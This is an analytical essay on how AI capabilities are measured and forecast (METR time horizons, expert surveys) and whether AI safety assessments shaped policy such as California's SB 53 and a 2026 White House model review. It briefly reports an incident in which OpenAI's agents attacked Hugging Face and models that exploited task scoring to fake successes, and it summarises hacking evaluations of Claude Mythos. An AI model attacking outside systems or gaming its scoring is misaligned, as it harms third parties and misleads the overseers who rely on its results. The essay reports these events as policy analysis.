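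Missing data limits measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. METR times human experts on software tasks, then calculates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds a given share of the time, usually 50% or 80%. Long tasks are expensive to time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision of the measure, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

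The measurements also go out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) used evidence from before December 2025 and put the best models' 50% time horizon at just over two hours. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's longest estimate was about five hours by mid-January and about 12 hours by early March. The report came out between those dates, so its figure was already too low when officials first read it. The 12-hour estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

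Experts can also read the same evidence differently. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records.

### How three assessments express uncertainty

The climate panel defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90% and "virtually certain" as at least 99%. In its 2021 report, the panel called human influence "very likely the main driver" of the retreat of glaciers since the 1990s. It also states its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

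Fixed terms let an official compare findings from different chapters. But a confidence level doesn't show why there is doubt, because "medium confidence" can describe limited evidence that experts interpret the same way or plentiful evidence that they dispute. Experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers tend to interpret the likelihood terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intends.

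Bengio and colleagues mostly express uncertainty in ordinary prose. They write that AI progress by 2030 "could plausibly range from stagnation to rapid improvement", and use the OECD's four scenarios to describe that range. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but only with a lot of human help. If progress slows, AI resembles a useful assistant. If it continues at today's pace, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

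Officials can use the scenarios to check whether a law would still make sense in each case, but not to decide which case deserves the most preparation, because the scenarios have no probabilities and "plausibly" could mean 5% or 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute supplied the report with some numerical forecasts, but these cover narrower questions, such as what share of America's electricity AI will use in 2030 (the median forecast is 7.4%).

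The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its July report as "a broad consensus among its members" and says that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This wording helped 40 people from very different fields publish within five months. But officials cannot tell which points members rejected, or whether all 40 accept a finding or, say, 25. This is a significant gap because the panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements.

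### What expert surveys show

Structured surveys can reveal disagreement that a consensus text hides. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks the same people for numerical forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers, so most of them do not build AI.

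The table gives median answers from two surveys in spring 2026, except for the last question, where it gives the share of each group. The institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
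| Year by which an 80% time horizon of eight hours is as likely as not | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Experts and superforecasters worry more than the public about a major accident or attack, but they are also more optimistic overall. These views are compatible because someone can expect both a disaster and large benefits.

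The median forecasts hide a lot of disagreement among the experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the variation in forecasts came about equally from each expert's own uncertainty and from differences between experts. An official who consulted only one expert would therefore miss about half of that variation, even if the expert described their own uncertainty fully.

Much of the disagreement is about how people will respond to AI. In the survey on major risks, forecasters generally agreed that faster progress raises the danger by leaving less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would make governments act before a global one could happen. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a 5% chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, compared with 1% if progress is slow. Both figures include a guess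 about future regulation, so a government that treated a low forecast as a reason not to regulate could make the forecast wrong.

Survey results are also easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms even very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does reach that agreement before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), although the institute presents 2050 as the median forecast in its heading.

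The institute made a more serious mistake in *Introducing LEAP*. It originally presented 23% as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would later judge that progress had been rapid. An expert who was sure progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% if they expected about a quarter of the panel to disagree. The institute corrected the text after critics pointed out the mistake.

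The wording of a question can also change experts' forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. But when they were asked about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

### Past statements compared with events

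The five statements below come from the January 2025 and February 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report.

| Edition | Statement | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Current AI lacks the capabilities to escape human control | Hundreds of agents attacked another company in July, but OpenAI did not lose control of them permanently |
| 2026 | Coding agents reliably finish some half-hour tasks | A model reached about three hours at 80% success in May |
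| 2026 | AI cannot solve maths problems that need novel insight | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October |
| 2026 | AI has a 50% chance of scoring 55% on FrontierMath, a test of hard maths problems, by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | It had scored 94% by September |
| 2026 | Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment | There was still no large effect by October |

Some of these statements were accurate when the experts made them but later went out of date. The half-hour figure described the models of late 2025 fairly well. In May, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of LEAP's forecasters had expected roughly that figure by the end of the year, but METR published it before their survey had closed. METR had changed its set of tasks in January, which may account for part of the increase.

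The improvement is probably larger than the figures show. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, and found that progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The FrontierMath forecast was wrong, and better timing would not have fixed it. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had scored 40% on the benchmark by the end of 2025. Researchers were even further off about open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

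The statement about control is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues repeated it in February 2026, and they define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The Hugging Face attack did not meet that definition, so it did not disprove the statement, but an official who had read only that sentence would still have been badly surprised in July. The UN panel warned on July 1 that nobody could guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and the warning proved correct within about a week.

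### Whether the errors lean one way

When forecasts of how models would perform in tests have been wrong, they have mostly been too low. Todd compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were the most mistaken, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Cotra, who works at METR, made software forecasts in January for the whole of 2026, and by early March she thought they were much too conservative.

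People have also overestimated the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised the figure to 75%. Officials who had planned around this forecast, the most dramatic available, would have been too early, though by less than many sceptics expected.

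Tests with checkable answers may also exaggerate how useful AI is at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based figures were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones. Naam's numbers imply that the models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of those tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are, but impossible tasks would have to account for a very large gap.

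METR's latest results also show a difference between checkable tasks and those that need judgement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Bengio and colleagues warned in February that tests often overstate how useful AI is in practice, and that warning has held up much better than their list of things AI could not do.

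Officials should therefore assume that, by the time an assessment is published, it understates what AI can do in maths, coding and hacking. It isn't clear that assessments also understate AI's effect on jobs or its ability to do messy work inside organisations.

### Shorter updates

Frequent updates are the obvious remedy for old findings, and Velasco and colleagues suggest adding short, targeted evaluations to comprehensive reviews. Assessors could also print a date and a growth rate beside every important number. METR currently estimates that time horizons double about every 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). At that rate, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of about seven, or between five and eleven given the uncertainty in the estimate. With the date and growth rate, an official could correct a half-hour time horizon without waiting for the next edition,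 though the correction would be wrong if the trend had changed.

But the quality of an update depends on the available data. Metavert reports that, as of October 2026, METR had published no 80% time horizon for several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On review, at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours also turned out to be illegitimate, for example because a model had exploited the scoring.

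### Access to company data

Companies hold much of the missing evidence, and outside experts can sometimes negotiate to see it. Anthropic redacted much of METR's study of Anthropic's research, but METR had secured the right to say that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Scientific panels could insist on the same terms, which would at least show officials where they had to rely on trust.

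Access to the redacted evidence doesn't end disagreement. METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

### Published dissent

Both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel could publish how many experts accept each main finding, with a sentence or two on why the others do not. An official would learn far more from "36 of 40 members agree" than from "broad consensus". A government that disliked the finding could quote the dissenters, and some experts might hesitate to disagree in public, though anonymous counts would reduce that pressure. The risk seems worth taking, because officials already hear from dissenting experts through lobbyists, usually without learning how many others share their view.

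### Numerical forecasts

Forecasts with numbers and dates are useful because people can check them later, whereas nobody can show that a claim like "progress could plausibly accelerate" was wrong. Such forecasts are also becoming much cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, while hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

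Forecasters who do well on one kind of question may not do well on another. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with strong records in AI forecasting earned them mainly by predicting technical progress, and have done worse on politics, economics and culture. Those subjects affect how dangerous a model will be in practice.

Officials choosing a policy also need conditional forecasts, such as how much the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack would fall if developers had to pass an audit. Alexander lists conditional questions as an unsolved problem for AI forecasters. Human forecasts of this kind are also hard to score, because once a government requires audits, nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

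## Whether assessments change policy decisions

Published assessments of AI have influenced how laws are worded and how officials describe risks, but it is hard to find a decision to regulate that one of them clearly caused. The closest case is California, where legislators rewrote a bill after an expert report came out. In Washington, the change of course in 2026 owed much more to one model's hacking ability and to politics than to any published assessment. Experiments with officials show that research can change policy, at least when the policy is cheap and one person can adopt it.

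### Three kinds of use

The sociologist Carol Weiss spent years studying how American officials use research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out a widely cited version of her classification, which divides these uses into three kinds.

In instrumental use, officials apply research directly to a particular decision. Suppose a minister plans to license frontier models, reads that audits would catch just as many dangerous models, and chooses audits instead. Proving that the research caused the change would require evidence that the minister had planned on licensing before reading it and that no other event explains the switch.

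In conceptual use, research gradually changes how officials understand a problem, without settling any one decision. Weiss thought this was the usual pattern. She observed in 1977 that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems" (quoted in Conaway). Proving conceptual use would need years of speeches, bills and memos in which officials start using an idea only after researchers introduce it, and some evidence of how the idea reached them.

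In symbolic use, which the council calls tactical, officials cite research to justify a decision they have already made. There is good evidence of this when the decision came before the report, or when officials quote only the convenient findings. The best test would be whether they would have made the same choice if the findings had been the opposite, but nobody can observe that.

The three kinds are a simplification, since *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) describes seven. One report can also serve several purposes, such as changing a bill's details and giving a governor an excuse to sign it.

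### Experiments with officials

The best evidence of instrumental use comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute talk on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited asked officials in each town whether it sent such letters.

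About 32% of towns in the uninvited group adopted the policy. Attending the talk raised the probability of adoption by an estimated 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3; 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points). This estimate applies to mayors who attended, and only 37.9% of those invited did, so inviting a mayor raised the probability by only about 4 points (10.3 × 0.379).

The mayors may have responded to the idea of sending letters rather than to the evidence that letters work. Hjort and his co-authors acknowledge this and can't rule out that a recommendation without the evidence would have worked as well. But many towns already knew about reminder letters, and tax officials in the invited mayors' towns also ended up with more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, which suggests that the findings themselves spread.

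In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials how much they thought a programme for young children would improve test scores, then offered them the results of real studies. The officials would give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a study's results. About three quarters changed their estimates after seeing one, but they took too little account of sample size. One study had 10.9 times as many participants as another. On simple statistical assumptions, it should have received 10.9 times as much weight relative to an official's existing belief, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much.

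*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) looked more closely at this kind of mistake. It surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About 21% were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Each person estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment, saw results randomly chosen to be better or worse than that estimate, and then estimated again.

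Someone who follows the rules of probability should revise an estimate by a fraction *k* of the gap between it and the new result, where

*k* = (variance of the existing belief) / (variance of the existing belief + variance of the new result).

Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 points and a study finds 4. If the study is as uncertain as the official's belief, the weight on the study, *k*, is 1/2 and the new estimate should be 3. If the study's variance is three times that of the belief, *k* is 1/4 and the estimate should be 2.5. The people in the experiment distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results. They also changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Together, the two biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than they should, with a range of likely effects 31% too narrow.

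Researchers showed about the same biases as policymakers, but the policymakers started out more confident despite knowing less about the programmes. People came closer to the correct answer when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals.

Good evidence often goes unused even when officials helped to produce it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed 30 American cities that ran 73 randomised trials of changes to their communications with residents. The cities adopted the tested change only 27% of the time. The strength of the evidence barely predicted adoption, which depended most on whether the trial had altered a letter or message the city already sent, because a city could keep using the improved version without setting up anything new.

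### How far the experiments apply to AI

A reminder letter costs little, offends few people and has a measured effect, and a mayor can order one alone. Licensing frontier models has none of these advantages. The UN panel found little evidence of how well any AI rule works, so nobody could give legislators a talk like the one in Brazil. The experiments show that officials are willing to learn from research, but a report on AI risks would probably have less effect on whether they pass a law.

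The findings on how officials read statistics apply more directly. An official who saw only the percentages from Hong's laboratory trial could conclude that AI is useless to would-be bioterrorists, although the results are also compatible with AI more than doubling their chance of success. An assessment could reduce that danger by printing the raw numbers, four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it, to show how little data there is.

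Policymakers are also influenced by who gives the advice. In a related experiment, *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and Kc) found that policymakers would accept a programme with a 5-point smaller effect on enrolment if a local expert recommended it. If the same is true of AI policy, a report by a state's own academics may influence its legislators more than a better report by an international panel.

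### California

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He asked for rules based on evidence and objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked three experts to lead a group advising the state: Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed the bill.

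The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. Rishi Bommasani, who had called for a high standard of evidence in a 2024 article, was one of the report's lead writers. The report took no position on any particular bill but recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside assessment of models.

| Recommendation in the report | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
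|---|---|---|
| Make developers more open about safety | Publish a redacted safety plan | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Set up incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, mainly for staff who handle safety risks |
| Encourage outside assessment and protect the researchers who do it | Yearly outside audits | Developers must describe any use of outside evaluators but need not use them |
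| Avoid relying on compute alone, and keep thresholds up to date | Compute and training cost | Compute and revenue, with yearly advice from a state department on updates |

Every measure that SB 53 shares with the report had some counterpart in SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed, so legislators can't have gotten the basic ideas from the report. The bigger change was that SB 53 dropped parts of SB 1047, including its general duty of care and its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

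The order of events strengthens the case that the report influenced the bill. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it was a placeholder that only stated an intention to legislate. The provisions he added in late February dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing centre. He added the duties on transparency and incident reporting in July, three weeks after the final report, and said they were based on its recommendations. The law's findings credit the group with "sound principles". But the US Senate had also voted 99–1 on July 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which removed a major reason not to pursue a stronger bill. The July amendments followed both the report and the vote, so their timing alone cannot show which mattered more.

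Legislators also used the report selectively. One version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but they removed the requirement before passing the bill. The law also still covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power, a limit Newsom had criticised in his veto message. If that criticism had been his main reason for the veto, he should have objected to SB 53 as well. More probably, SB 53 was politically easier to sign because it was less demanding, faced less opposition from industry and had the backing of experts he had chosen.

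The California report supplied much of SB 53's content and helped justify it, but the demand for a law predated the report. It is the best example here of instrumental use, mixed with a good deal of symbolic use. It had advantages that most assessments lack: the governor had asked for it, local experts led it, and it came out while legislators had a bill they could amend.

The International AI Safety Report also had some indirect influence on SB 53. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July 2026 in which policy specialists said that the law's incident reporting rules draw on both that report and the California report. California and New York have also coordinated their definitions of an incident, so wording from an assessment can reach a state that did not commission one.

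### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four dangers that developers should examine in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, published six months before the code, covered versions of all four. The report's Chair, Yoshua Bengio, also led one of the groups that drafted the code.

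Most of the list has an older source, the AI Act, though it looks like direct influence from Bengio's report. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before even the interim version of the report. The Act's introductory text mentions the same four types of weapon, offensive hacking and problems of control. The report's section on weapons covered only biological and chemical ones, so the code follows the Act more closely on this point. The code is more likely to have taken manipulation from the report, because the Act's list mentions disinformation but not manipulation more broadly.

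The report did not cause the EU to write a code either, because the Act required one by a set deadline. At most, the report supplied some of the wording and helped the drafters agree on which studies to take seriously. Even that is hard to separate from Bengio's own influence, since he could have brought the same ideas to the code without writing a report.

China may offer a clearer example of borrowed vocabulary. Some speakers at the July discussion said that the International AI Safety Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks now appears in Chinese AI law and affects how officials there track problems. Tanner and colleagues don't name the speakers or the laws, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the speakers are right, this would be an important conceptual use, because American and Chinese officials can compare incidents more easily when they sort them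 into the same categories. The speakers disagreed about whether Chinese officials consider the risks equally serious, and shared categories wouldn't show that they do.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN panel published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and presented it directly to governments the following week at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where all 193 member states could take part. The EU's representative spoke there of the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, stressed adoption and economic growth.

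The report came too late to shape much of the meeting. Governments, companies and other groups had already spent six months in consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most others put safety first. The Geneva dialogue could not make binding rules and produced no decision for the report to influence. Its co-chairs said that success would depend on practical action rather than new declarations.

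The report may have had some conceptual influence. Several speakers at the July discussion thought it had given the UN a way to talk about safety and security as well as capacity. Others found the Geneva meeting abstract and its next steps unclear. These impressions came from a small group of specialists within three weeks of the meeting. A change in what governments ask for would be better evidence. If many of them rank safety higher before the second dialogue in May 2027, the panel could claim some credit, but the attack on Hugging Face would be an obvious alternative explanation.

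The UN report has so far had no visible effect on the diplomacy it accompanied. The dialogue is due to meet only once more under its present mandate. Unless governments extend that mandate, the panel could lose its main audience just as officials are getting used to its reports.

### Why Washington began reviewing models

President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. In April 2026, administration officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Within weeks, the White House was planning to review new models before release.

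| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The second International AI Safety Report comes out without American backing |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| May 4 | The press reports that the White House is considering reviews of new models |
| May 21 | Trump cancels the signing of an executive order |
| June 2 | Trump signs a weaker version, with a voluntary review |
| July 1 | The UN panel publishes its preliminary report |
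| Mid-July | CNBC reports that the White House is deciding who gets new models |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| September 29 | AI companies sign the White House accord |

Mythos is the most convincing trigger. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability, and Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes the White House rushing to understand what it could do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an outside test by the AI Security Institute, found that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the takeover would take a person 20 hours.

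That network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The British testers concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. In later tests by the AI Security Institute, a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also completed the takeover in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos did so in six.

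The text of the June order fits this explanation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs security agencies to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and use the results to decide which models the review covers. It does not direct them to test for help with biological weapons or for loss of control, which are prominent in both the international report and the UN panel's. If those assessments had been the main influence, the review would probably be broader.

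The release of Mythos may have sped up a change that was already under way. One person told Axios that officials had been working on a testing framework for government purchases before the release. Many of the ideas under discussion also came from the Biden order that Trump had revoked, which required developers to share the results of their own safety tests. The administration therefore didn't need a new report to know what a review might look like.

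Public opinion gave the White House another reason to act. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) attributes the change to "the midterms and Mythos". It cites polling in which nearly twice as many voters had negative views of AI as positive ones, and says a group of Trump's supporters, led by Steve Bannon, was urging him to vet models. The CHRO Association, a business group, also suggested that the elections had played a part. Both are outside interpretations, not accounts from participants. Public concern had been growing since 2021, so it better explains why a review became politically attractive than why officials took one up in the month after Mythos appeared.

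The Week's *AI* relays a report that the White House pushed out its AI czar, the investor David Sacks, in March, leaving the industry with one fewer ally. But Sacks still had plenty of influence, so his departure explains less than it seems to. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that he got the review limited to 30 days and kept voluntary, and pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount that even the deferential version planned for May fell apart about three hours before the signing, after last-minute calls. Strong evidence about Mythos put a review on the agenda, but lobbying strongly influenced its terms.

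Another explanation is hostility to Anthropic, which could explain why the government treated the company harshly but not why the review covers its rivals too. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), policy analyst Adam Thierer said in June that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". The government put a hold on the company's Fable 5 model, and the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But officials also made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and were looking for ways around the ban on Anthropic's products so that agencies could use Mythos.

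The summer's incidents came too late to cause the June order. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House was choosing which organisations got early access to new models and had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. CNBC's report came out four days before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

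The attack better explains what the White House did in September. The June order is about people using models to break into computers, while the September accord addresses the weakness the attack had exposed by requiring companies to monitor their own models for dangerous behaviour and let outsiders check that the monitoring works. The administration still hadn't embraced regulation, and according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vance presented the accord as proof that working with companies was better than regulating them.

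Published assessments are the least likely cause of any of this. Officials were still trying to stop state safety bills two months after the international report came out, and the UN panel's report came a month after the June order, which cites no scientific assessment. Presidents rarely cite such reports in orders, so the missing citation is weak evidence by itself, but the timing and the narrow focus on hacking also suggest that the assessments were not the cause. The reports may still have influenced how officials think about AI through the specialists who advise the government, but outsiders can't easily check this while the government's testing framework is unpublished.

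A report commissioned by the White House's SI Force may provide a clearer test. It is about risks that the international report already covers, but officials may want newer evidence, or conclusions they can cite without relying on a body they declined to back. If the new report leads the administration to review models for biological risks or loss of control, which the June order left out, that would be good evidence of instrumental use. If it only supports the existing review, its use will have been mostly symbolic.
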